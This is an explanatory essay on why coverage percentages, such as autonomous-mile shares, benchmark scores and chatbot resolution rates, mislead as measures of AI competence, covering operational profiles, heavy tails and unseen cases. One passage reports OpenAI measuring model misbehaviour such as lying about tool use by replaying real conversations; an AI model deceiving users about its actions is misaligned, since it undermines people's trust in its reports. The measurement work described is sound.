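# Why coverage percentages mislead as measures of AI system competence

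## What a coverage percentage claims

A coverage percentage is the share of some set of cases that a system handles. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems regularly publish such figures. A trucking company gives the share of miles that its software drives without help, a laboratory gives the share of exam questions that its language model answers correctly, and a seller of customer-service software gives the share of queries that its program resolves. The figures put very different systems on one scale, and the distance to 100 looks like the work that remains. Readers can easily mistake them for measures of competence, meaning how far someone could leave the system to do the job alone.

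Every coverage percentage is a fraction. The denominator is the number of cases somebody decided to count, and the numerator is the number of those that met somebody's test of success. The percentage has no meaning until both the cases and the test are specified, and changing either can change it greatly even if the system stays the same.

### Three published figures

PlusAI, a California company that writes driving software for heavy trucks, publishes three percentages about that software every six months. For the first half of 2026, it reported 99.8% for miles driven autonomously, 85.2% for trips completed without remote assistance, and 93.4% for "safety case readiness" (PlusAI, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate.

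The figures differ so widely because they are defined differently. PlusAI (2025) originally defined the first as the share of the distance driven by the software on a specified route that involved no intervention from a remote operator or the safety driver in the cab. The second is the share of trips completed without any such intervention. Suppose the trucks make 100 trips of 250 miles each. At 99.8%, 50 of the 25,000 miles don't count as autonomous. At 85.2%, those 50 miles fall within about 15 trips, a little over three miles in each. The two figures are therefore compatible, but the first alone suggests a truck that hardly ever needs a person, while the second alone suggests one that needs a person on about every seventh trip. The third figure measures how complete the company's file of safety claims and supporting evidence is, rather than a share of driving, and some of the work it covers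 is desk work, such as identifying hazards.

Comparing companies is harder still. Aurora, another developer of self-driving trucks, scores its loads on an autonomy indicator. Its *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported that 95% of loads on the software version chosen for launch earned a perfect score, compared with 88% across all the versions it ran that quarter. Aurora and PlusAI also define success differently. Aurora marks a load down for on-site support, according to its *4Q24 Shareholder Letter*, whereas PlusAI fails a trip for remote help. Ranking Aurora's 95% above PlusAI's 85.2% would therefore be a mistake, or at least a guess. Aurora also reported 100% on its own measure of safety-case completeness, but for a single route, Dallas to Houston, on which it had approved driverless trucks to run by day and in clear weather.

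Percentages for language models come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the set's size as 43 problems, two of which are public and normally excluded from the score. A score of 97.6% is therefore 40 right answers out of the remaining 41, one short of a perfect score.

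To solve a FrontierMath problem, a model must submit a short computer program that returns the right answer. A right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, so a long derivation with a slip at the end scores the same as a blank. Epoch AI also changed the problem set in June 2026, correcting 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removing seven.

OpenAI's announcement shows how much a coverage percentage depends on both the cases chosen and the test of success. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the results, so it built an in-house version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out the logic of a program without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of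 the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% of the same tasks within four attempts.

The customer-service figure comes from Salesforce (2026), which announced in September that it had bought Fin, formerly named Intercom. Fin's AI agent answers customers by chat, email and phone, and Salesforce gave its average resolution rate as 76%. Fin changed the denominator of this rate in the summer of 2026. Sher, in *Update to Fin performance metrics*, explains the change using an invented company with 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750 of them, but in 250 of those the company's own rules sent the customer to a member of staff before Fin had the opportunity to answer. Fin resolved 250 of the remaining 500. The old resolution rate was 250 out of 750, or 33%, and the new one is 250 out of 500, or 50%. Under both definitions, Fin resolved 25% of all conversations.

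The new definition is reasonable if the aim is to learn how well the program answers, because it leaves out questions the program never had the chance to answer. But a manager deciding how many staff to keep needs the 25%. If a company's rules let Fin answer half of all conversations and Fin resolved 76% of those, 62% of all conversations would still be left for staff.

The numerator of a coverage percentage can include cases the AI didn't resolve. Intercom counts a resolution when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, or when the customer leaves without asking for more help. The second kind, an "assumed resolution", can include both customers who got what they came for and customers who gave up. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate*, a guide for buyers, says that the industry has no standard definition of "resolved" and that differences between vendors can move reported rates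 by 20 to 30 percentage points. It advises buyers to ask whether a vendor counts customers who simply stop responding. Intercom's definition includes some of these customers, though the guide says Fin excludes those who express dissatisfaction or come back with the same problem.

### Four meanings of coverage

Coverage percentages mislead partly because "coverage" has at least four meanings, and people switch between them. Two terms from driving help distinguish these meanings. A scenario is a situation as it unfolds over a short time, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic. An operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds) in which an automated driving system is meant to work. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines both terms formally.

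Suppose a car's developer has listed 200 types of scenario within the car's operational design domain and written 1,000 tests, with more tests for the harder types. The engineers run every test. The car passes all the tests for 190 of the types and fails all the tests for the other ten, which are hard and so account for 200 of the tests. On the car's route, those ten types make up one in every thousand scenarios, and the car fails in all of them.

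| Meaning of coverage | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenario types handled | 190 of 200 types | 95% |
| Share of occurrences handled | 999 of every 1,000 scenarios met on the route | 99.9% |
| Share of test items passed | 800 of 1,000 tests | 80% |
| Share of the test list tried (test coverage) | 1,000 of 1,000 tests | 100% |

The developer could truthfully advertise any of these as the car's coverage.

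Of the four figures, only the share of occurrences depends on where the car drives. On a route where the ten hard types make up 12% of scenarios, it falls to 88%. Engineers call the distribution of cases in actual use the operational profile. PlusAI's share of miles and Fin's resolution rate are shares of occurrences, though Fin's is calculated after some filtering. The FrontierMath score is a share of test items.

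The share of types has a different weakness, because someone has to decide what a type is. A left turn across traffic can be one type, or ten if it is divided by the speed of the oncoming car. Zhao and colleagues note that any division of a continuous quantity such as speed into steps is somewhat arbitrary. If the developer of the imaginary car split each of the 190 handled types into ten and left the failed ones whole, the car would handle 1,900 of 1,910 types, or 99.5%, without having improved.

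Test coverage is the easiest to misread. The term comes from software engineering, where testers use it to decide when to stop. It measures only what they have tried, so a car that failed all 1,000 tests would still have 100% test coverage. Zhao and colleagues point out that even after full test coverage, the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the testing and fixing, is still unknown. Safety-case readiness is probably closest to this meaning, since it also tracks progress through a list of work. However, it requires the company to have evidence for each claim, not just to have attempted it.

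A coverage percentage is also different from a failure rate, which is the number of failures per unit of use, such as per mile or per request. Zhao and colleagues separate probabilities, which run from 0 to 1, from rates, which have no upper limit. The share of occurrences handled gives a probability: a car that handles 99% of the scenarios it meets has a 1% chance of failing in each. To get failures per mile, one also has to know how many scenarios a mile contains:

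failures per mile = scenarios per mile × (1 − share of occurrences handled)

A figure of 99% means a failure every 50 miles on average if there are two scenarios per mile, but every 1,000 miles if there is one scenario every ten miles. "Failure" also needs a definition, because different studies use it to mean a death, a crash, a near miss or a human taking back control.

### From counting miles to counting edge cases

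Before developers of self-driving cars talked about shares of cases, the idea was to drive a very large number of miles and count the failures. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)*, Philip Koopman (2020) explains that the industry moved away from that approach because showing that a car is safe this way would take billions of road miles, more than anyone will drive.

Simulated miles are only a partial substitute for real ones. Koopman argues that driving a real mile tests whether the car performs and also exposes it to whatever odd things the world contains. A simulator can test performance, but it exposes the car only to the odd things somebody has already put in. Koopman's example is a test car that went to Australia and misjudged its distance from kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. Simulated miles without kangaroos would not have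 revealed the problem, however many the car drove.

The alternative was to find the unusual situations, or edge cases, and deal with them one at a time. The standard ISO 21448 takes this approach to the "safety of the intended function", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design itself can't cope. Engineers look for edge cases, reduce the risk from each, and continue until they judge that they have found enough. Koopman describes an imaginary zoo of all possible edge cases, and developers measure progress as the percentage of the zoo they have covered.

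Koopman thinks this is useful and wants more of it, preferably with separate figures for planning edge cases, such as an awkward left turn, and perception edge cases, such as a yellow blob that might be a person or a loose tarpaulin. But nobody has a complete list of edge cases, so a developer can calculate only the share of known ones it has covered. Koopman suggests also tracking how often new edge cases turn up. Even after a million miles without a new one, though, the developer would know only that new ones have become hard to find. Rare cases may still be so numerous that together they are common, a pattern known as a heavy tail.

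How much this matters depends on the job. Koopman imagines a system that helps a driver recover from a mistake and succeeds 90% of the time (a figure chosen for illustration). That is a clear gain as long as the system doesn't cause a crash when it fails, because 90 of every 100 mistakes now end well that might not have, and the driver is no worse off in the other ten. For a car with no driver, 90% is nowhere near enough, and Koopman asks for "lots of nines". The driverless car's percentage also covers everything that happens on the road, whereas the helper's covers only the driver's mistakes, which are a small part of any journey.

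### From 99% to nearly competent

People rarely quote a coverage percentage for its own sake. They usually want to get from "the system handles 99% of cases" to "the system is nearly competent", meaning that it is about one percent short of something that could do the job alone. The conclusion doesn't follow from the figure by itself. It needs further premises, which usually go unstated, and the sections that follow test each of them:

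1. The list is complete. The cases below the line are all the cases that the job contains, or a fair sample of them.
2. Cases are weighted as in use, so that a situation that arises every day counts for more than one that arises once in ten years.
3. Failures are equally bad, so that the number of failures is a good guide to the harm they do.
4. The comparison is fair. A score of 99% is high next to what a person, or some very simple rule, would get on the same cases.
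5. Failures are independent. When the system fails in one place, it is no more likely to be failing everywhere else at that moment.
6. One success predicts the next. A system that has handled a case once will handle it again, including when the details or the wording change a little.
7. Unhandled cases end safely, because the system stops, declines or hands over to a person (engineers call this a fallback).

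Someone can fully accept the 99% and still reject the conclusion by denying any one of these premises. A false premise can also mean that the system is better than its score. This happens to the second premise, for instance, if the list of cases is much harder than the real job. Some uses of a system also depend less on certain premises than others do. Koopman's driver-assistance example does well at 90% largely because the last premise is easy to grant there, since a person is still at the wheel when the system fails to help.

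## Weighting cases by how often they occur

The imaginary car's 99.9% depended on its operational profile, meaning how often each type of scenario came up on its route. Nobody can calculate such a figure without that profile.

*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines an operational profile as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Musa wanted developers to divide their effort among a system's functions according to how much people use them. Musa (1999) gave the example of a telephone service whose operations included answered voice calls with no pager involved (probability 0.18), unanswered ones (0.17) and faxes (0.15). These three operations make up half of all use, so a fault in one of them would soon affect many customers.

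A car's operational profile is a probability distribution over scenarios. Zhao and colleagues point out that an operational design domain is like an operational profile without the probabilities. If a company announces that its cars drive in a certain city, in rain, at up to 50 miles an hour, the public learns what conditions the cars may encounter but not how often.

### One robotaxi, three percentages

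Zhao and colleagues use the profile to define a probability of failure per scenario: the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in use. If the scenarios fall into n classes, this is a weighted sum:

θ = θ₁ × Op₁ + θ₂ × Op₂ + … + θₙ × Opₙ

Here θᵢ is the probability that the car fails in a scenario of class i, and Opᵢ is that class's share of all the scenarios the car meets in use.

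The table applies the formula to an invented robotaxi. A failure is any scenario in which the car acts wrongly or stops and needs help.

| Scenario type | Share of encounters | Probability of failure | Failures per million scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 95% | 0.0001 | 95 |
| Unprotected turns | 4% | 0.002 | 80 |
| Roadworks | 0.9% | 0.02 | 180 |
| Dark traffic signals | 0.09% | 0.10 | 90 |
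| Child running into the road | 0.01% | 0.05 | 5 |
| All scenarios | 100% | 0.00045 | 450 |

If handling a type means failing in under 1% of its scenarios, the robotaxi handles two of the five types, or 40%. Its average success rate across the five types is 96.6% if each type counts equally, and 99.955% if each is weighted by how often it occurs. The operator can estimate how many failures to expect only from the weighted figure.

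The last column is also a guide to where engineers should work. Roadworks make up less than 1% of encounters and cause 40% of the failures. Ordinary traffic, in which the car almost never fails, causes slightly more failures than dark signals, in which it fails one time in ten. Halving the failure probability in roadworks would prevent 90 failures per million scenarios, whereas a perfect fix for children running into the road would prevent five. (Nobody would leave the children until last on that account, but the reason is the harm per failure, which this formula ignores.)

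If the city digs up its main streets, so that roadworks rise to 9% of encounters and ordinary traffic falls to 86.9%, the same software fails about 2,060 times per million scenarios instead of 450, roughly 4.6 times as often. The 40% and the 96.6% don't change, because neither uses the frequencies. Even the weighted success rate falls only from 99.955% to 99.794%. Profiles also differ from place to place, which complicates any comparison of crash rates between cities. Zhao and colleagues name new roads and roadworks as reasons why a car's profile keeps changing, and they regard tracking it as an old software problem that is harder with cars.

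Each failure probability in the table is itself an average over a smaller profile of scenarios. Suppose 90% of the roadworks on the route occur by day, when the car fails in 1% of them, and 10% at night, when it fails in 11%. The average is the 2% in the table. Engineers who ran half their roadworks tests at night would measure 6%. They can correct for this by weighting each result by how common that kind of scenario is on the road, divided by how common it was in the tests. Each daytime result counts 1.8 times and each night result 0.2 times, which brings the estimate back to 2%. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Zhao and colleagues note that it's the usual remedy when testers favour difficult scenarios within a class, but it works only if the testers know, at least approximately, how they picked the scenarios.

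### Finding faults and measuring reliability

Testers have good reasons to ignore the operational profile. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for defects to remove, from operational testing, which aims to establish how reliable the software already is. Debug testers, also called directed testers, look wherever faults seem likely, while operational testers draw test cases at random from the profile.

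The results of directed tests don't measure reliability, because they depend on how the tester divided the tests among the types of case. Suppose engineers give the robotaxi 1,000 tests, 200 for each row of the table. Equal numbers of tests produce the plain average, a pass rate of 96.6%, so they should expect about 34 failures. That failure rate, 3.4%, is about 76 times the rate on the road. If they ran all 1,000 tests on dark signals, they'd expect a failure rate of 10%. If they left out roadworks and dark signals, they would miss the types that cause 60% of the failures.

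Counting the faults found doesn't measure reliability either. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams, who studied large IBM software systems in 1980 and found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once every 5,000 years of normal operation. A team would have to remove a thousand of these to prevent as many failures as removing a single 5-year bug would. Directed testing may find many 5,000-year bugs, but customers will notice no difference when the team fixes them.

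Directed testing can't measure a car's reliability, and Zhao and colleagues show that it isn't always the better way to improve it either. They adapt a model from Frankl and colleagues to compare mile-based testing, in which scenarios turn up as they do in ordinary driving, with scenario-based testing, in which engineers choose them. In their model, the car has one fault, which causes a failure in a share q of the scenarios met in use. If a test reveals the fault, the engineers remove it completely and introduce no new one. After t mile-based tests, the chance that every test has missed the fault is (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected probability of failure per scenario is q(1 − q)ᵗ.

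In one of their two examples, the fault is spread evenly over all the classes, as a perception error might be. If each chosen scenario has a probability d of revealing the fault, the expected probability of failure after scenario-based testing is q(1 − d)ᵗ. This is lower than after testing on ordinary driving only if d is greater than q, which means the engineers' scenarios must provoke the fault more often than ordinary driving does. Engineers hope for this when they design difficult scenarios, but it isn't guaranteed.

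In the other example, the fault is confined to one class, and the engineers divide their tests equally among n classes. Scenario-based testing is more likely than mile-based testing to find the fault if that class makes up much less than 1/n of real encounters, and less likely if it makes up much more. The invented robotaxi has five classes, so the dividing line is 20%. Suppose its only fault affects one in ten encounters with dark signals. In 1,000 mile-based tests, the car would meet about one dark signal, and the chance of finding the fault would be about 9%. Scenario-based testing, with 200 tests on dark signals, would almost certainly find it. If the only fault instead affected one in 10,000 scenarios in ordinary traffic, it would cause nearly the same number of failures on the road. Mile-based testing would again have about a 9% chance of finding it, but scenario-based testing, with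 just 200 tests in ordinary traffic, would have about a 2% chance.

Zhao and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept, and real cars have many faults and imperfect fixes. But the model does show that no one kind of testing is always better. Directed tests can even yield an estimate of reliability if engineers record results by class and then apply the weighted formula.

### Replaying real conversations

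OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company tried operational testing on language models. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an older model, replaces the older model's reply with one from the new model, and counts how often the new replies show misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, it compares that rate with the rate in real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in advance.

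Across the models studied, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were closer to a factor of ten. For comparison, OpenAI used deliberately difficult prompts of the kind it already relies on for launch decisions. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum post on the work, the GPT-5.4 study looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This is probably the clearest evidence from language models that tests chosen to be hard poorly predict how often things go wrong in use.

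OpenAI keeps the difficult prompts because replay can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Replay also requires real traffic, which outsiders rarely have. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. An outside auditor could therefore get useful estimates from public conversations, though they would be less accurate than those OpenAI gets from its own data.

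### Benchmark content and real usage

A benchmark score usually gives every question the same weight, as *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) observes. The list of questions then serves, intentionally or not, as an operational profile. If 40% of the questions concern algebra, the score describes performance for a user who spends 40% of the time on algebra.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the weighted formula to language models, with kinds of task in place of kinds of scenario. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions for high-school students. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. For a user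 whose questions are 90% like BoolQ and 10% like RACE-H, the weighted scores are about 87% for GPT-4o and 89% for Sonnet. For a user with the opposite mix, they are about 59% and 85%. GPT-4o's RACE-H score may have more to do with the test set-up than with the model, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82%. Either way, the more a system's success rate varies between kinds of task, the more its overall score depends on the user's mix of tasks.

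Benchmarks can leave out common uses of language models. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used a dataset in which Anthropic had matched more than four million Claude prompts to tasks in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. The 100 most common tasks, out of about 35,000, accounted for just over half of the prompts, and the top 500 for just under 80%. Miller and Tang sorted the top 100 into six kinds of use and found that the benchmarks reported by leading AI companies covered three of them: technical assistance, finding information and summarizing. A wider search found two benchmarks for writing, but no widely adopted one for reviewing work or for putting data in order. Data work was a small part of use, but reviewing work was relevant to 59% of the use they examined, second only to technical assistance.

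Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared benchmarks with employment instead. They used a language model to match a sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software such as a web browser, to O\*NET occupations and skills. Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks, though the field accounts for only 7.6% of US jobs. Much of the work in other fields is physical and no such agent could do it, so fields that are already largely digital make a more informative comparison. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, yet these fields supplied 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples.

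Wang and colleagues also calculated that the benchmarks together cover 85.4% of the skills in the catalogue. But the examples are heavily concentrated in two skills, getting information and working with computers, which together represent less than 5% of employment. A skill counts as covered after a single example, so the percentage doesn't measure how much testing each skill received.

The two studies assume different profiles. Benchmarks contain far too much programming relative to employment, but they look less lopsided relative to what people ask of Claude. Anthropic (2026) found in the January edition of its *Economic Index* that computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations on its website and nearly half of the traffic from customers who build Claude into their own software. Neither profile is simply right, because usage records omit tasks that people have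 stopped requesting because the model does them badly, and employment figures include work that nobody would give to a chatbot. A company choosing a model would do better to weight cases by counts of its own requests.

A benchmark that counts each gap in a model's knowledge once can understate the errors users meet if their questions fall more often in the wide gaps. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to pylons holding up a bridge, with weaker planks where the pylons are further apart. If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing it walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. With pylons scattered at random, the weighted average is twice the plain average. This result assumes that users' questions are spread evenly along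 the bridge, but the usage data show that they cluster. If developers put most of their effort into the areas where questions cluster, users might meet fewer errors than an unweighted benchmark suggests.

### How much of a job AI can do

The same weighting problem affects claims about the share of a job that AI can do. Anthropic's earlier work counted a task as covered if it appeared often enough in conversations with Claude. By that count, 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and 4% in at least three-quarters. The January edition combined all the data so far, which raised the 36% to 49%. Some of the rise may come from the combining itself, since a task that has appeared once stays on the list. The count also gives equal weight to a task that fills the day and one that comes up once a month, and it doesn't measure whether Claude did the task well.

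To correct for this, Anthropic introduced "effective AI coverage". This measure multiplies Claude's success rate on each task in an occupation by the task's share of working time, adjusted for how often workers do the task, and adds up the results. The formula is the same as Zhao and colleagues', except that it uses successes instead of failures and hours instead of encounters.

The new measure reorders the occupations. Data entry workers move up. Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, or 22%, but one of these, reading and entering data from documents, takes more of their time than any other task. Suppose, with invented figures, that this task fills 70% of the day and Claude succeeds at it 80% of the time, while the other covered task fills 5% of the day and Claude succeeds at it 60% of the time. Effective coverage is then 59%. Radiologists also move up, because interpreting images and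 writing reports dominate their day. Microbiologists move down because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the hands-on research with laboratory equipment that takes most of their time. Anthropic's summary of the findings also lists teachers and software developers among the workers AI affects less than the task count suggests.

Effective coverage is a better measure than the task count, but it is still unreliable. Claude estimated its own success rates from the conversations. Users also choose what to bring to Claude, and Anthropic acknowledges that if they avoid tasks they expect it to fail at, the observed rates will overstate what Claude could do across the whole job. A conversation can also match a task without replacing the work. For example, a teacher who discusses a lecture with Claude still has to give it. The data are from November 2025, so the figures will be out of date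 for current models.

### The case for equal weights

With equal weights, anyone can recompute the score, and a designer can't quietly adjust the weights to favour one system. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can set up the environment in which software runs, originally gave its four layers of checks weights of 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.20. Its designers later switched to 0.25 each, and the overall order of the seven models stayed the same.

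The alternatives can also look arbitrary. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives two sets of mathematics problems a combined weight of 70%, though few products other than homework tutors would get such a mix of questions. It calls the weighted score illustrative and also reports results under other weights, including equal ones. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* learns a weight for each question from people's preferences between models. These weights are based on data, but they depend on whose preferences the researchers collected.

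Usage also changes, so a score weighted by last year's use may be a poor fit for this year's. Computing and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of conversations on Claude's website in March 2025 to 34% in November, while educational tasks rose from 9% in January to 15%. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that long tasks carried out by agents were a growing share of use, and it had to change how it measured use to keep up. But if the weights followed every change, it would be impossible to tell whether a score had improved because the model was better or because the mix of requests was easier.

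These are good reasons to keep an equally weighted score for comparing models over time. But that score doesn't estimate how often a model will succeed in use, and equal weights aren't neutral even for comparisons. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) found that when third parties measured thirteen benchmarks a second time, equal weighting raised those benchmarks' share of the total weight from 33.8% to 44.1%, merely because they now appeared twice. Rankings can also change with the weights. *BenchScope* (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for six benchmarks, and a different model came first in 38% of the draws. In all, 23 models came first under at least one set of weights. The order in *FDE-Bench* may have been stable partly because its weights changed so little.

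Developers can publish the success rate and number of tests for each class of case instead of choosing one set of weights. An operator whose city is about to dig up its main streets could then set the share of roadworks cases to 9% and learn in advance to expect more than four times as many failures.

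## Rare and unseen cases

The weighted formula uses a frequency and a failure probability for each type of scenario, so a type that nobody has listed adds nothing to the sum. Suppose the invented robotaxi also meets a sixth type that its engineers haven't thought of. This type comes up once in every thousand encounters, and the car fails at it half the time. That adds 500 failures per million scenarios to the 450 in the table, which more than doubles the real failure rate, but the percentages calculated from the five listed types stay the same.

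Engineers can also leave a case off the list because they believe the car will never encounter it. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although Waymo hadn't cleared that car for freeways. The car stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that a driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A list of scenarios for that car would have had no freeways, so even a score of 100% would not have shown how the car would behave on one.

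A system may handle cases that its developers never listed. A driver who has never seen a sofa in the road will usually steer round it, and a well-designed self-driving car may do so too. But the share of known cases a system handles doesn't show whether it will handle unlisted ones. To learn about those, developers have to measure how often new cases still turn up, or how the system performs on cases that nobody picked.

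### Koopman's two lists

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, gives an example of how much the missing cases can matter. A car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. It meets each kind of surprise once every 100 million miles if there are 100 kinds, or once every 100 billion miles if there are 100,000. The car is equally dangerous either way. The developer drives a billion test miles and then fixes every kind of surprise the car has met.

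| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises met in a billion miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Meetings with each kind, on average | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds found | Nearly 100% | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

If the car meets a kind of surprise once every m miles on average, the chance that it hasn't met that kind after t miles is about e^(−t/m). After a billion miles, with 100 kinds, t/m is 10, and each kind has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of remaining unseen. With 100,000 kinds, t/m is 0.01 over the same distance, so about 99% of the kinds remain unseen, even after about a thousand repairs.

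In both versions the developer could truthfully announce that it had fixed 100% of known surprises.

More driving would lengthen the interval very slowly. To double it to two million miles, the developer would have to find half of the 100,000 kinds, which would take about 69 billion miles. Waymo's total rose from 170 million miles in December 2025, according to Understanding AI, to 271.3 million in June 2026, according to Waymo's safety page. That is about 100 million miles in half a year, and at that pace 69 billion miles would take more than 300 years.

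The 100,000 kinds form a heavy tail. Safe Autonomy's 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* warns that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. It is less certain that real roads have such a tail. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide that introduces the idea.

### The chance of meeting something new

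A developer can partly settle the matter from its own records. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

probability of something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

Suppose a test fleet logs 200 odd objects in the road: 110 ladders, 60 mattresses, 22 loose wheels, and eight other things that turned up once each. The estimated share of future odd objects that will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen only once divided by the total number of objects, which is 8 ÷ 200, or 4%. So even if the car handles all 11 known kinds, which is 100% coverage of those kinds, about one odd object in every 25 will still be something new.

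This works because the next object the fleet encounters is in much the same position as an observation removed at random from the 200. The removed observation's kind will be missing from the other 199 only if the fleet recorded that kind once, which is true of eight of the 200. The chance that the next object is of an unseen kind is therefore about 8 in 200, or 4%.

The estimate can distinguish Koopman's two lists well before the car has driven the billion miles, and the developer doesn't need to know how many kinds of surprise exist. After 100 million miles, the car has met about 100 surprises with either list. If there are 100 kinds, about 37 will have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is about 37%. If there are 100,000 kinds, nearly all of the 100 surprises will be of different kinds, so the estimate is close to 100%.

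Engineers need to log every encounter with an odd object, including the ones the car now handles. Once they have fixed a kind of surprise, it stops causing failures, so a log of failures alone would consist almost entirely of new kinds. The estimate also depends on how finely they sort the entries, since nothing is ever new if every entry reads "object in road", and nearly everything is if they record the colour and angle of each ladder. The method relies on next month's roads being like last month's, and it estimates only how often new things will turn up, not how dangerous they'll be.

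### Counting the bugs fixed

Ordinary software can also have a heavy tail, as the 5,000-year bugs in Adams's IBM study suggest. Such a bug would cause a failure about once every 5,000 years on one machine. If 10,000 customers ran the program all year, it would cause about two failures among them, which is presumably how anyone noticed bugs so rare.

Suppose a program has 1,005 known bugs. On one machine, a thousand of them each cause a failure once every 5,000 years on average, and the other five each cause one every five years. Together, the thousand rare bugs cause 0.2 failures a year and the five common ones cause one. A team that fixes all the rare bugs can report that it has dealt with 99.5% of the list, but it will have prevented only one failure in six, because the five remaining bugs cause the other five.

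How much rare faults matter probably depends on whether the common ones have been fixed. This would explain why rare faults can seem unimportant on Adams's evidence but are all that matters in Koopman's second list. While common faults remain, they cause most of the failures and testers find them quickly. After engineers have removed them, nearly all the remaining failures come from rare faults, and each further repair makes almost no difference, so the count of bugs fixed can keep rising long after the failure rate has stopped falling.

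### Rarity without a heavy tail

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, complain that people in the field use the phrase "long-tail challenge" without defining it. They argue that the real difficulty is the rarity of dangerous situations in a very complex environment, whatever the shape of the distribution. A car whose only fault kills someone once every 100 million miles would have no tail of faults, but its developer would still have to drive about 100 million miles to see the fault once.

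*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), an earlier version by Liu and Feng, explains the role of complexity. Weather, light, road layout and the behaviour of every other road user all vary, and the combinations multiply. Even ten such factors with five settings each give nearly ten million combinations.

A dangerous combination can consist entirely of ordinary things. Koopman's slides include software that failed to detect a person because the person was next to a light pole. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Liu, who runs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, says that about 95% of driverless cars' accidents and disengagements happen in situations people find routine. A developer's list can therefore include pedestrians and light poles and still omit the combination that causes a crash.

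Rarity also makes it harder for a car to learn. After each batch of training examples, software adjusts the car's neural network in the direction, called the gradient, that would have improved its results on that batch. If one example in a million is informative, about 999 of every 1,000 batches of 1,000 examples contain nothing useful. Liu and Feng prove that in this situation, under idealised assumptions, the estimated gradient has at least a million times the variance it would have if the software ignored the uninformative examples. They add that the usual remedies for unbalanced data can handle ratios of common to rare examples of up to about a thousand to one, but in safety-critical driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one. The problem gets worse as the car gets safer, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

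This is a good objection to imprecise claims about tails, but it doesn't change Koopman's arithmetic. Whether surprises are worth fixing one at a time depends on how many kinds there are. One repair fixes the car with the single fault, while a thousand repairs barely improve the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise. But however many kinds there are, their rarity determines how much driving it takes to learn or measure anything.

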